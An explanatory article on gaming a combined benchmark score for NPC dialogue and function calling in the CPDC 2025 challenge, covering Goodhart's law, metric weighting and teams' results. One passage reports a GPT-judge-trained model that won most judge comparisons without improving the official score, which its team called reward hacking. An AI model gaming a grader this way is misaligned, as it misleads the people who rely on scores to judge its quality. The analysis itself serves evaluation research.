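# Gaming a benchmark score that combines persona dialogue and function calls

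## Persona dialogue, function calls and Goodhart's law

Some benchmarks give an AI agent a single score for both talking in character and calling the right functions to complete a task. A developer can raise such a score by improving one ability while making the other worse, or without improving either. The best-documented case is the Commonsense Persona-Grounded Dialogue Challenge 2025 (CPDC 2025), a competition to build computer-controlled video game characters, known as non-player characters (NPCs).

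In a typical turn, a player in a weapon shop asks for the attack power of a weapon on display and why it would be good in misty weather. *Iterative Prompt Engineering for NPC Dialogue Generation* (Minari, Ueno and Lee) reproduces this example from the challenge's training data with its reference answer, which is two function calls, check_attack and check_description, each with the item name "Man Gauche". The player calls the weapon only "it", so the agent must work out from the context which weapon the player means. The game returns the information, and the agent must pass it on in the shopkeeper's voice. *Efficient Tool-Calling Multi-Expert NPC Agent for Commonsense Persona-Grounded Dialogue* (Nuriyev, 2025) reproduces a record in which the shopkeeper is Luna, 57, and it is five o'clock on a rainy summer afternoon.

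Persona dialogue is conversation in which the agent must speak as a given character and keep to that character's facts and manner. A collection of such turns on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data, features a guild receptionist named Zara, who is 36, shy and fond of jogging. When a player remarks that the clouds have cooled the day, Zara agrees and explains that hot weather makes running unpleasant. The player had not asked about running, a detail that comes from Zara's profile.

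A function call is a structured request by the model to run a named function with stated arguments, such as check_price(item_name). *Model Fusion with Multi-LoRA Inference for Tool-Enhanced Game Dialogue Agents* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes two kinds of function in the challenge. Tool functions fetch information, such as a price, and action functions do something in the game, such as selling an item. A program can usually check a call against a reference answer, but a reply in character has no single right wording, so graders use learned similarity metrics or an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's output.

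The case for testing persona dialogue and function calls together is that players want NPCs that can handle both. AIcrowd (2025), the platform that ran the challenge, complained that most NPCs are repetitive and struggle to balance small talk with completing tasks, and it set the goal of one framework that does both. The organisers' 2023 challenge was on human-like replies, and for 2025 they added actions in a game world. *MCPDial* (2024), a dataset for the game Minecraft, had already combined dialogue and function calls. Alavi, Rao and colleagues built it from 250 NPC personas and a list of 20 functions, with annotators writing whole conversations around them.

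A better argument is that some failures happen between calling functions and writing dialogue. Nuriyev gives the example of a player who asks about a sword. The lookup returns a price of 300 gold, an attack value of 15 and a note that the sword suits night battles, but the untrained model mentions only the attack value. The call was right, and the reply may have been perfectly in character, but it left out most of what the lookup returned. Minari and colleagues found the reverse case, in which their agent looked up a "Power Bow", which does not exist in the game, instead of the Avis Wind. The lookup failed, and the stage that writes the reply could not detect the mistake. Separate tests of function calling and dialogue can easily miss both failures.

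### The 2025 challenge

Sony Group Corporation sponsored CPDC 2025, according to AIcrowd's *Commonsense Persona-Grounded Dialogue Challenge Official Rules*, and entries ran from 9 April to 30 June 2025. It was a shared task of the Wordplay workshop at EMNLP, a large conference on natural language processing. There were three tasks:

- Task 1, task-oriented dialogue, requires function calls where the situation needs them. It scores the calls and also the wording of the reply.
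- Task 2, context-aware dialogue, requires only replies that fit the character, the world and the conversation so far.
- Task 3 ranks systems on both.

Task 3 has no test conversations of its own. AIcrowd ran each Task 3 entry on the tests for Tasks 1 and 2 and averaged the results, and human judges then compared the finalists' dialogue. The automatic Task 3 score is thus a composite score, one number computed from the scores of several abilities, and it adds no information to the Task 1 and Task 2 scores. Teams still had reasons to try to raise it. Task 3 carried $12,000 of the $20,000 in prizes, and an entry there also competed automatically on the other two leaderboards. In SIGdial's *Invitation to Participate*, a notice to dialogue researchers, the organisers asked for models that "balance conversational fluency with task execution", and a team that took this at face value would work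 on the average.

Each task had two tracks. In the API track, every team used the same model, OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini, and could not fine-tune it. *Deflanderization for Game Dialogue* (Buakhaw, Kerdthaisong and colleagues, 2025) gives the limits as two calls to the model per utterance, 2,000 tokens of input and 200 of output per turn, and seven seconds to answer. (A token is a word or piece of a word.) The track was almost entirely a contest of prompts (AIcrowd described it as entirely one), but Huang, Lian and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive AI NPCs Powered by LLMs*, also wrote code to correct the model's function calls. When the prompt ran too long, their code cut the least relevant functions and the less central parts of the persona. The material for persona dialogue and for function calls had to fit within the same 2,000 tokens.

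In the GPU track, teams could train and submit any model that ran on one graphics card with 48 GB of memory and answered within the same seven-second limit. Several of the leading teams chose Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba, and trained LoRA adapters for it. These are small sets of extra weights added to a fixed base model, and a system can swap them while it runs. Both gpt-4o-mini and Qwen3-14B were small models even in mid-2025, so their scores help show how the mechanisms work but are weak evidence of what current models can do.

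The organisers supplied 40 training conversations for Task 1 and 40 for Task 2. Each record describes the game world, the character's persona and role, the time, place and weather, and background knowledge (about 20 weapons, in the shop conversations), and points to the available functions. Each turn has a reference reply and, where needed, reference function calls. Wang and colleagues write that every NPC in the training set is a weapon merchant, but Buakhaw and colleagues count 20 merchants and 20 guild receptionists in the Task 2 file. The second account looks right, since Zara is a receptionist and Minari and colleagues' examples from the training data include quests as well as weapons.

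Forty conversations are very few to train on, so most teams generated more. Nuriyev used a commercial model to enlarge the set by nearly 300%. Each new conversation kept the structure of an original but changed the surface details, so a medieval merchant might become an armour supplier on Mars. Huang and colleagues assembled about 30,000 dialogues, nearly all synthetic, and found that ordinary fine-tuning on them made Qwen3-14B slightly worse.

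No later edition seems to have taken place. AIcrowd's *Winners & Call for Paper* counts the 2025 edition as the second, after 2023. In May 2026, AIcrowd's challenge forum listed nothing about a third, and its latest activity was in January, in a thread on prize money.

### Goodhart's law

The general problem is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. In 1975, while an adviser at the Bank of England, he wrote in a paper on British monetary policy that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". He was referring to relationships between the money supply and the rest of the economy that had looked stable in past data but broke down when officials tried to use them to guide policy. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the law its popular form in a 1997 article on the auditing of British universities: "When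 a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

Strathern's version is easier to remember, but Goodhart's is more useful here because it describes a tendency and concerns a particular regularity that one can check. For the dialogue half of CPDC 2025, that regularity is the correlation between automatic scores and human ratings. In AIcrowd's *Final Evaluation Process*, the organisers reported that the correlation was high. They worried, as Goodhart might have, that it would weaken as teams kept improving their models if they relied on one metric, so they used two. Read literally, Strathern's version would also mean discounting every gain that a team made while watching the leaderboard, and some of those gains were plainly real.

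David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018) distinguishes four ways a proxy can fail. A proxy is the quantity that people measure and optimise in place of the quality they want.

The regressional variant needs nothing more than an imperfect proxy. Whoever picks the highest score picks luck along with quality, so a team that tries fifty prompts and keeps the top scorer should expect part of its lead to vanish on new conversations. In the simplest model the score M is the sum of true quality G and an independent error X, both normally distributed around zero. The expected quality of a system that scores m is then

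E[G | M = m] = m · σ²_G / (σ²_G + σ²_X),

where σ²_G and σ²_X are the variances of quality and error. If the error has a third of the variance of true quality, the fraction is three quarters, and a prompt that beats the average by 0.020 is really better by about 0.015. The best-scoring prompt is still the best bet in this model. Its score just flatters it.

The extremal variant occurs when optimisation pushes the proxy outside the range in which it tracked the goal. In ordinary replies, mentioning a detail or two from the character's past may well go with better acting, but an agent that recites its whole biography at every turn is outside that range. In the causal variant, the proxy correlates with the goal but does not cause it. For example, if players bring harder questions to good shopkeepers, those shopkeepers will make more lookups, but forcing a poor agent to look something up every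 turn will not make it a good one.

In the adversarial variant, another party exploits the score for its own ends. For example, a vendor who knows that the judge model gives higher scores for fantasy vocabulary can stuff an agent's replies with it and advertise the result. The first three variants can happen even when a team is sincere, so "gaming" here means raising a score without raising the quality it is meant to measure, whether or not anyone intends it.

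### Four things that look alike on a leaderboard

Suppose a team changes its agent, resubmits it and sees one component score go up. The agent may really be better at that ability, and either no worse at the other (an improvement) or worse at it (a trade-off). The team may have gamed the score, knowingly or not. Or the rise may be noise that would disappear if the team submitted the same agent again.

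| | Ability whose score rose | Other ability | If the same agent runs again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real improvement | Better | No worse | The gain returns |
| Real trade-off | Better | Worse | The gain and the loss both return |
| Gaming | No better | Could go either way | The gain returns |
| Noise | Unchanged | Unchanged | The gain shrinks or vanishes |

Repeat runs can only separate noise from gaming, improvement and trade-offs. Telling gaming from improvement requires a second measure that the team was not optimising. In a trade-off, both component scores may be accurate, but the composite misleads anyone who takes it as a sign that the agent is good at both. A single change can also involve more than one of these categories.

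The clearest real improvement in the challenge came from showing the model the full conversation when it chose a function. AIcrowd's starter code showed it only the player's latest line. With this change, Minari and colleagues raised their Task 1 score from 0.416 to 0.512. Wang and colleagues made the same change with a different model and went from 0.457 to 0.478, with Task 2 unchanged at 0.595. The gains differ considerably in size, but both teams' Task 1 scores rose. The reason is visible in the data, since a model that sees only "what's its attack power" may not know which weapon to look up.

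Wang and colleagues saw a possible trade-off when they then trained an adapter for function calls. The Task 1 score rose further, from 0.478 to 0.536, while the Task 2 score fell from 0.595 to 0.588. Task 2 was below its starting point in all four versions of the adapter they scored, which hints that the drop is real. But the drop is small, and the four versions were three checkpoints from a single training run plus the average of those checkpoints, so their agreement is weak evidence.

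The best evidence of gaming comes from Huang and colleagues. They trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that scores several answers to the same prompt and reinforces those above the group's average. An LLM judge designed by the team scored the dialogue. The trained model beat the original in 85.4% of comparisons under that kind of judge, but adding the same training to the team's improved prompts moved the official Task 2 score from 0.61 to 0.60. A drop of 0.01 means little by itself, but the large gain on the measure the team had optimised did not carry over to the official test, which it had not optimised for. The team called the result reward hacking, the usual term for gaming by a trained model.

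Noise is the hardest of the four to rule out, because the teams' reports rarely include the information needed to do so. After their fix to the conversation history, Minari and colleagues made four more changes to their prompts, and the two component scores moved by 0.001 to 0.007 each time. They report no repeat runs or error estimates. One of the changes added worked examples of function calls to help with Task 1, but the Task 1 score fell by 0.002 and the Task 2 score rose by 0.005. Minari and colleagues treat this as an unexpected effect of the examples, but it could also be due to chance. Noise is also hard to rule out on the leaderboard, where the three prize-winners in Task 2 of the API track had automatic scores of 0.626, 0.623 and 0.621. That spread of 0.005 is no larger than the Task 2 rise that followed the worked examples.

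## How the combined score is calculated and what it rewards

CPDC 2025 scored its entries automatically from three measures. The Function score rates the agent's function calls, BLEURT rates how close a reply is to a reference reply, and the CPDC score is an LLM judge's mark for the dialogue. AIcrowd combined them by plain averaging. Write F for the Function score, C for the CPDC score after rescaling to run from 0 to 1, and B₁ and B₂ for BLEURT on the test conversations of Task 1 and Task 2. Then

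Task 1 = (F + B₁) / 2

Task 2 = (C + B₂) / 2

Task 3 = (Task 1 + Task 2) / 2 = F/4 + B₁/4 + C/4 + B₂/4.

Function calls make up a quarter of the Task 3 score, the LLM judge's rating another quarter, and similarity to reference replies the remaining half. Someone who knew only that Task 3 averages a function-calling task and a dialogue task would probably expect function calls to count for half.

Function calling affects more than its own quarter of the score. A Task 1 reply often has to pass on what a lookup returned, so a wrong call leaves the reply without the price or attack value that the reference contains, and B₁ will usually fall along with F. The LLM judge scores only Task 2 replies, which need no function calls, so when a shopkeeper has to look something up and then answer in character, BLEURT is the only automatic check on the answer.

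To compute F, the organisers compared the function names, argument names and argument values in each call with the reference. They accepted values that did not have to be exact if their meaning was close enough to pass a threshold. They broke ties in Task 1 by the higher Function score, and ties in Task 3 by the higher Task 1 score. The Task 1 rule may have decided first place in the GPU track, where two teams, including Wang and colleagues, scored 0.640.

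### How BLEURT and the CPDC score work

*BLEURT* (Sellam, Das and Parikh, 2020) bases its metric on BERT, an earlier Google language model. The network takes the reference and candidate sentences together as input and encodes the pair as a vector v. A final linear layer turns v into a predicted rating, ŷ = Wv + b, and training reduces the squared difference between ŷ and the human rating.

Human ratings are scarce, so Sellam and colleagues first trained the network on about 6.5 million altered sentences. They made these from 1.8 million Wikipedia passages by blanking out words for BERT to refill, translating sentences into another language and back, or deleting words at random. The network learned to predict nine signals about each altered sentence, such as its word overlap with the original and whether one contradicted the other. They then tuned it on human ratings of machine translations.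 On a 2017 translation benchmark, its ratings had a correlation of 0.818 with human ratings, compared with 0.475 for BLEU, the standard word-overlap metric.

This method suits translation better than dialogue, because two good replies to a player may have nothing in common, while two good translations of a sentence mean the same thing. BLEURT also doesn't take the player's question or the character's profile as input. If the reference has Zara talk about running and the agent has her talk about the cool guild hall, the agent loses points even if both replies are in character.

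The CPDC score was meant to avoid this problem. *ComperDial* (Wakaki, Mitsufuji and colleagues, 2024) introduced it as CPDScore, using entries from the 2023 challenge. Six trained annotators rated replies from 97 dialogue agents and two people on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers then wrote prompts that asked an LLM for the same kind of rating. In the detailed version, the LLM receives the conversation, some facts and the reply, and rates how human the reply is, from 1 (incoherent) to 5 (feels like talking to an actual person). They tried the prompts with and without a reference reply and averaged three runs of the LLM.

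They also wrote a version of the prompt for whole dialogues, in which the judge looks at seven replies together and marks the agent down for repetitive patterns and long-windedness. Under that prompt, the judge counts any reply of more than twenty words as too long.

Wakaki and colleagues found that the judge matched human ratings much better than BLEURT did. On individual replies, BLEURT's correlation with the human ratings was 0.347. The best version of the judge, GPT-4 with the detailed prompt and no reference, reached 0.714. Squaring these correlations shows that, in a straight-line fit, BLEURT accounts for about 12% of the variation in human ratings and the judge for about 51%. When the researchers averaged the 105 replies from each system, the correlations rose to 0.810 for BLEURT and 0.943 for the judge, because errors on single replies partly cancel. These higher figures are the relevant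 ones for a leaderboard, which compares averages.

Even so, they may be less reliable for the 2025 challenge. The 99 systems differed widely in quality, and ranking a good system above a bad one is easier than ranking two good ones. BLEURT's agreement with people also varies between datasets. On an older set of persona conversations, Wakaki and colleagues report a reply-level correlation of only 0.065 for BLEURT, while their GPT-4 judge stayed above 0.6. AIcrowd gave no figures for the high correlation it reported in 2025. If BLEURT is the weaker metric, it is odd that it has twice the judge's weight in Task 3.

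The quarter of the score that comes from the judge may not measure persona very directly either. The human annotators were told to consider persona consistency, but none of the published prompts lists it as a criterion. The short prompt lists humanness, fluency, coherency, consistency, engagingness and overall quality, and the detailed one covers only humanness. A reply could do well on those criteria while sounding like someone other than the person in the profile. AIcrowd changed the prompt for 2025 because the new conversations involved much more background knowledge, and the new wording may have fixed this problem.

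### What a gain in one component can buy

The Function score (F) and the rescaled judge score (C) each have a weight of a quarter in the Task 3 score. A gain of 0.10 in F therefore adds 0.025 to Task 3, which offsets a fall of 0.10 in C.

That fall is probably 0.4 points on the judge's 1 to 5 scale. AIcrowd states that it normalised this scale to 0 to 1 but gives no formula. The natural choice is linear, C = (s − 1)/4, where s is the judge's mark. (Dividing by 5 would make the fall 0.5 points, but the lowest possible score would then be 0.2 instead of 0.) If F is roughly the share of items that match the reference, one more match in every ten items offsets a full-grade drop in four of every ten replies, for example from "fair enough" to "neither good nor bad". Few players would be likely to accept that trade.

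The choice of judge model can change the score by a similar amount. AIcrowd's *Submission #252070*, an entry from the 2023 challenge, has two CPDScores, 4.62 and 4.31, apparently from GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 as judges. Under linear rescaling, the difference is 0.077 in C, or about 0.019 in a Task 3 score. This is harmless if every team has the same judge, but it makes scores from different judges hard to compare.

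BLEURT has a different rate because the composite score counts it twice, once for each task. A change in the agent's general style affects its replies in both tasks, so a 0.05 fall in BLEURT on both sets cancels a 0.10 gain in the judge's score. Suppose a team makes its shopkeeper livelier and the judge's score rises, but BLEURT falls because the replies are now less like the short, plain references. The team could see no change in its composite score and drop the idea.

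The largest single gain that Wang and colleagues report gives a sense of how much these rates allow. They added the shop's list of weapons to the input for function calling, which helped the model fill in the arguments. Their Task 1 score rose from 0.536 to 0.682 while Task 2 stayed at 0.588. To cancel that gain, Task 2 would have had to fall to 0.442. If the whole fall had come from the judge, it would have been about 1.2 points on the five-point scale. So a team could have made this improvement, let its dialogue get worse by more than a full grade and still come out level. (Wang and colleagues did nothing of the kind.)

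### Nominal and effective weights

Economists and statisticians have studied the same problem in league tables of universities and countries. Most such tables are weighted averages, according to the OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008). Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011) argue in *Ratings and rankings* that the nominal weight, the one written in the formula, sets how much gain in one component offsets a loss in another. It generally does not show how much each component matters to the result, though people read it that way.

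Their example is a university dean who rates staff by the plain average of three scores, for publications, teaching and administration. If the publication scores have a variance of 7, the other two have a variance of 1, and all three are uncorrelated, publications account for 78% of the variance in the final rating. Although the dean gave all three the same weight, teaching and administration account for only 1.6% each under this measure, because staff hardly differ in those scores.

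Correlation can have a similar effect. If the dean puts all three scores on the same scale, but teaching and administration correlate at 0.7, the squared correlation with the final rating is 0.66 for both teaching and administration and 0.23 for publications. In CPDC 2025, B₁ and B₂ come from the same metric applied to the same agent, so they may well reinforce each other too.

One measure of a component's real influence is its effective weight, which the psychometricians Stanley and Wang introduced in 1968. For a composite y that adds up components xᵢ with nominal weights wᵢ, it is

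εᵢ = cov(y, wᵢxᵢ) / var(y).

The effective weights add up to 1. The Task 3 score combines the Task 1 and Task 2 scores, each with a nominal weight of 50%. In the reports by Buakhaw and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues, Task 1 scores range from 0.33 to 0.68, while Task 2 scores range only from 0.53 to 0.62, apart from two very weak baselines. Task 1 should therefore have most of the effective weight.

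It is better to work out the effective weights within one set of experiments than to pool everything, because the conditions differed. Llama-3.1-8B with the organisers' starter code scored 0.329 on Task 1 in Wang and colleagues' report and 0.439 in Buakhaw and colleagues'. Applying the formula to the published scores gives these results:

| Systems compared | Effective weight of Task 1 | Effective weight of Task 2 |
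|---|---|---|
| Buakhaw and colleagues, API track, six prompts | 96% | 4% |
| The same without the best prompt | 47% | 53% |
| Buakhaw and colleagues, GPU track, seven systems | 40% | 60% |
| The same without the two weak baselines | 77% | 23% |
| Wang and colleagues, one model before function-call training and four trained versions | 108% | −8% |

A task's effective weight evidently depends on the systems being compared as much as on the formula. In the API track, the best prompt scored 0.587 on Task 1 and the other five scored between 0.422 and 0.441, so nearly all the variation came from the gap between the best prompt and the rest. Without that prompt, the two tasks count about equally, though the remaining differences are small enough to be partly noise. In the GPU track, the two baselines scored 0.333 and 0.354 on Task 2, while Qwen2.5-7B, which is similar in size to one of them, scored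 0.587. Something other than size probably caused the baselines' low scores, which alone make Task 2 look decisive.

The negative figure in the last row means that versions with better Task 2 scores tended to have lower composites. Paruolo and colleagues consider the possibility of negative values a flaw in the measure, since a share of the variance cannot sensibly be below zero. They prefer the correlation ratio, which is the share of the composite's variance that would disappear on average if one component were held fixed. Here the negative sign is useful because it shows that the average rewarded a team for worse dialogue scores.

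Rankings show Task 1's influence more consistently than effective weights do. Sorting Buakhaw and colleagues' six API prompts by Task 1 score gives the same order as sorting them by Task 3 score, except that one neighbouring pair swaps places. The same is true of the seven GPU systems. Task 1 scores determined most of the order in both lists, even where Task 1's effective weight was below half.

Function calling probably mattered less in separating the top teams, whose scores were close. The three prize-winners in Task 1 of the GPU track scored 0.640, 0.640 and 0.632, a spread of 0.008. The three in Task 2 of that track scored 0.619, 0.618 and 0.597, a spread of 0.022, although human judges helped choose them. Once the leading teams have all found the big improvements in function calling, small differences in dialogue can affect the ranking again.

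A designer who wanted equal influence could divide each component by its standard deviation before averaging. Paruolo and colleagues point out that this corrects for unequal variances but not for correlations between components. In most of the six indices they studied, no set of non-negative weights could give the components their stated importance. Equal influence may also be undesirable here, because a noisy component should sometimes have a low effective weight. Task 2 differences of a few thousandths may be noise, and rescaling would make them count as much as the large and mostly real differences in Task 1.

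In *Weights and importance in composite indicators*, Becker, Saisana and colleagues (2017) regard negative correlation between components as a sign of a conceptual problem in an index. They cite a sustainability index whose reviewers recommended showing the components separately for this reason. A score combining function calling and persona dialogue would have the same problem if improving one regularly made the other worse.

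### Where a team spends its next hour

The weights also affect what teams work on. Suppose a team has H hours and spends hᵢ of them on component i, whose score xᵢ(hᵢ) rises more slowly the longer the team works on it. To get the highest composite, the team should always spend its next hour where

wᵢ × (expected gain in xᵢ per hour)

is largest. In Task 3, the two tasks have equal weights, so the weights drop out and only the gain per hour matters. The team works on whichever score is easier to move, whatever players would prefer.

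Wang and colleagues raised their score on Task 1, function calling, by 0.146 by adding the weapon list, which raised Task 3 by 0.073. To improve Task 2, dialogue, they had three commercial models write new training replies, trained a separate adapter on each model's output and averaged the adapters. That raised Task 2 from 0.587 to 0.615, and therefore Task 3 by 0.014. They do not report their hours, but the dialogue work seems to have taken more effort for a fifth of the gain. It made sense to improve function calling first and turn to dialogue once the easy improvements had run out.

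The simple model leaves out side effects. An hour spent on function calls can also change the dialogue score, and the team will keep any change that raises the composite. For example, a change that raises Task 1 (function calls) by 0.03 and lowers Task 2 (dialogue) by 0.02 raises the composite by 0.005, so the team keeps it, which is within the rules. A game studio that cared twice as much about dialogue would weight function calls at one third and dialogue at two thirds, and the same change would lower its score by about 0.003.

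This is close to a well-known problem in the economics of pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, consider a worker with several tasks, some of which the employer can measure better than others. If the tasks compete for the worker's time, a bonus for the measurable task draws effort away from the rest. In a standard example, a teacher whose bonus depends on test scores spends less time on curiosity and creative thinking. When the neglected task is important enough and hard enough to measure, the employer may do best to pay a fixed wage with no bonus. They stress that this can hold even when some of the work can be measured well and workers respond strongly to bonuses.

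In the challenge, the organiser corresponds to the employer, the team to the worker, and the AI agent to the worker's product. Function calls resemble the task that is easy to measure, and good acting resembles the one that is harder to measure. The theory would predict that teams put too much work into function calls even if they were all honest and cared about their characters.

The analogy is imperfect. The organisers did score dialogue, so the theory applies better to qualities that no component measured, such as whether a character is still enjoyable to talk to after ten hours of play. An employer can also respond by paying a fixed wage, but a competition has no equivalent because it has to rank its entrants. Finally, the economic model assumes that workers dislike risk, so a noisier measure should carry a weaker bonus. The weights in CPDC 2025 are round fractions, and nothing in AIcrowd's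 account suggests that the organisers adjusted them for noise.

A more basic difference is how the tasks interact. In the economic model, they compete for the worker's time and attention, but an hour spent on one does not directly undo work already done on the other. Two abilities of an AI agent can share the same weights or prompt, so work on function calls can make existing dialogue worse, even if the team has unlimited time. It can also improve the dialogue, because an agent that looks up the right sword can describe it accurately.

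## When better function calling costs dialogue quality, and when it does not

Wang and colleagues, who won the GPU track, give the most detailed account of how function-call training affected dialogue. They trained an adapter only on the function calls in the Task 1 conversations. With it, the Task 1 score rose from 0.478 to 0.536 and the Task 3 score from 0.536 to 0.562, while the Task 2 score fell from 0.595 to 0.588.

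The gain was about eight times the loss. Even if the whole loss came from the LLM judge's half of Task 2, it amounts to roughly 0.06 points on the judge's five-point scale, which few players would notice and which could be chance. The scores during training also fit poorly with a trade-off between the two abilities. The model scored 0.518 on Task 1 and 0.592 on Task 2 after one pass through the data, 0.522 and 0.591 after two, and 0.508 and 0.586 after three. The third pass lowered both scores, which looks more like overfitting to a tiny dataset than a trade-off, in which the calls should have kept improving while the dialogue got worse. Averaging the weights from the three passes raised Task 1 to 0.536 but recovered little of the Task 2 loss.

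It isn't clear why the Task 2 score fell, since Task 2 conversations need no function calls. The model may have made needless calls. The system asks for function calls first and treats the turn as a lookup turn if it gets any, so a needless call changes the input to the step that writes the reply. The adapter may also have stayed on while the model wrote its replies. Wang and colleagues' account leaves both possibilities open. The first problem would require better decisions about when to look something up, and the second would require separate weights.

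Wang and colleagues also tried xLAM, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that Salesforce optimised for function calls. With the organisers' starter code, it scored 0.463 on Task 1, slightly above Qwen3-14B's 0.457 and far above the ordinary Llama-3.1-8B's 0.329. It did much worse than the other candidates on Task 2, though they give no figure. The function-call training seems to have hurt its Task 2 performance, but the Llama base may be the cause, since the ordinary Llama-3.1-8B also did very badly on Task 2 in Buakhaw and colleagues' tests. Without Task 2 scores for both Llama models under the same conditions, nobody can tell how much the training lowered xLAM's score.

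A loss was avoidable if another version of the system, with the same base model, does at least as well on both tasks. When no such version is known, the loss may be a real limit, or the teams may not have found the better version. Wang and colleagues' final system, also built on Qwen3-14B, scored 0.655 on Task 1 and 0.615 on Task 2. Both scores are well above the starting point, although they come from the second round of the challenge and the earlier scores come from the first.

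### One set of weights for two jobs

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights to reduce its errors on the training examples. The same weights also produce the shopkeeper's lines. If the examples are all function calls, training can make those lines flat because nothing penalises that change, an effect researchers call interference.

Nuriyev, who came second in the GPU track, first trained a single adapter for function calls and dialogue together. The quality of the conversation dropped, though he gives no scores for that version. He then divided the work among three components that share one copy of Qwen3-14B:

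- An adapter for function calls reads the player's message and decides whether to call anything. Nuriyev added a dummy function named reply to its list, which the adapter picks when no lookup is needed.
- If the adapter picks reply, the original Qwen3 model answers with no adapter at all. It never sees the list of functions.
- If the adapter calls real functions, the game runs them, and a second adapter turns the results into an answer in character. The system blocks this adapter from producing the markers that open and close a function call.

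In this design, the original model handles ordinary conversation, so training on function calls cannot change the weights behind it. A wrong decision to call a function can still do harm, such as looking up a sword when the player only wanted to chat about the rain. On the public leaderboard, the system scored 0.664 on Task 1, placing second, and 0.613 on Task 2, placing first. Nuriyev reports an average response time of three seconds and memory use under 30 GB, so splitting the work this way fitted easily within the limits.

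Wang and colleagues also found that merging training data for different jobs, such as function calls and dialogue, hurt performance, and they too give no scores for this. In the first round, they trained one adapter to write all replies, whether or not they followed a lookup, and it did worse than Qwen3-14B without fine-tuning. A likely reason is that replies after a lookup tend to be about facts, such as what a weapon does, while the others are closer to small talk. In the second round, they used three adapters, one for function calls and one for each kind of reply.

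They also gave each adapter different information. The function-calling adapter received the conversation and the weapon list but not the lore about the game's world, because the lore made its calls worse. For replies after a lookup, they included the character's role and persona, the results and the weapon descriptions, but left out the lore. For the remaining replies, they kept the lore and left out the weapons. A single prompt for all three jobs would have contained material that helped one job and hurt another.

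These reports make a reasonable case for splitting the work, but neither isolates the effect of sharing weights, because both changed the prompts along with the adapters, and Wang and colleagues also used new training data. Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From State to Action*, ran a cleaner comparison on function calling. They divided each turn into four steps: record the state of the task, decide whether to act, choose which functions to call and in what order, and write the calls. They trained Qwen3 models of five sizes on 11,111 conversations, and compared a single adapter for all four steps with a separate adapter for each, using the same base models, conversations and training settings.

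Separate adapters raised the rate of successful calls by only 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points (from 94.5% to 94.9% with Qwen3-14B). Dividing the turn into steps helped much more. The shared-adapter version beat an ordinary one-step model by about 4 points with Qwen3-14B and by more than 6 with the smallest model. Guo and colleagues did not measure persona or reply quality, so their result can't rule out a conflict between function calling and playing a persona. It does show that one small adapter can learn several related jobs from thousands of conversations. The challenge teams had 40 per task, plus whatever they generated, and Wang and colleagues link the trouble with merged training data to the small sample.

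### Talking before calling

Interference between weights can't explain problems in the API track, where participants did not train the model. *Talk Less, Call Right* (Ruangtanusak, Taveekitworachai and Pipatanakul, 2025) reports that gpt-4o-mini, when playing a character, gives overly long answers and misuses functions, for example by calling ones that do not exist. In a sample of 13 turns from Task 1, the model missed a call in six, and in five it started talking in character before making the call it needed.

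Thirteen turns are too few to estimate how common the problem is, but the mechanism makes sense. A language model writes its output in order, so a reply written before a lookup can't include its results. The usual API-track system also called the model twice, first to choose functions and then to write the reply. If the model writes dialogue in the first call instead of choosing functions, the second call has no results to use.

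Ruangtanusak and colleagues give the example of a player who asks to join the Commercial Escort quest. With an earlier prompt, the agent welcomed the player to the quest without calling any function. With their final prompt, it looked the quest up first and then confirmed. (The new behaviour is still questionable, since the call only fetches the quest's details and does not sign the player up.)

Their final, rule-based prompt has an action-first rule. If the player mentions an item or a quest, the agent must attempt one matching call before it writes any text. Other rules tell it to combine several lookups into one and to use the exact argument names. The character's voice has its own part of the prompt, separate from the rules about actions. They compared this prompt with four others on the leaderboard:

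| Prompt | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisers' baseline | 0.442 | 0.597 | 0.519 |
| Basic role prompt | 0.451 | 0.595 | 0.523 |
| Improved role prompt | 0.448 | 0.617 | 0.533 |
| Automatically optimised prompt | 0.464 | 0.613 | 0.538 |
| Rule-based prompt | 0.531 | 0.611 | 0.571 |

The rule-based prompt beats the organisers' baseline by 0.089 on Task 1 and 0.014 on Task 2. Compared with the improved role prompt, it scores 0.083 higher on Task 1 but 0.006 lower on Task 2. Most of this apparent trade-off arises because the rule-based prompt keeps only part of the improved role prompt's dialogue gain over the baseline. No prompt in the table is best at both tasks, so better function calling may still reduce dialogue quality slightly, by less than 0.01 on Task 2.

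A prompt may not do what its writer intended. Ruangtanusak and colleagues wrote the improved role prompt after studying failures such as invented functions and endless loops of calls, and they added instructions on how to use the functions properly. Compared with the basic role prompt, it barely changed the Task 1 score but raised the score on Task 2, which involves no function calls, by 0.022.

### Changes that raised both scores

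Several teams improved function calls and dialogue together:

| Team and change | Model | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, context engineering | gpt-4o-mini | 0.46 → 0.55 | 0.58 → 0.62 |
| The same | Qwen3-8B | 0.36 → 0.49 | 0.55 → 0.61 |
| The same | Qwen3-14B | 0.38 → 0.53 | 0.56 → 0.60 |
| Buakhaw and colleagues, plainer role-play | gpt-4o-mini | 0.422 → 0.436 | 0.598 → 0.614 |
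| The same team's best prompt | gpt-4o-mini | 0.422 → 0.587 | 0.598 → 0.615 |

Huang and colleagues use "context engineering" to mean a set of changes to the model's input and to the processing of its output. When the prompt is over the token limit, their code drops up to three of the functions least relevant to the player's last message and then, if necessary, shortens the descriptions of the rest by a tenth at a time. It also trims the persona, beginning with minor details such as hobbies. After the model writes its function calls, more code replaces ">" with "more than" where the game expects words, merges several small lookups into one, removes conflicting actions such as selling an item that the player has equipped, and checks the arguments against the game's data.

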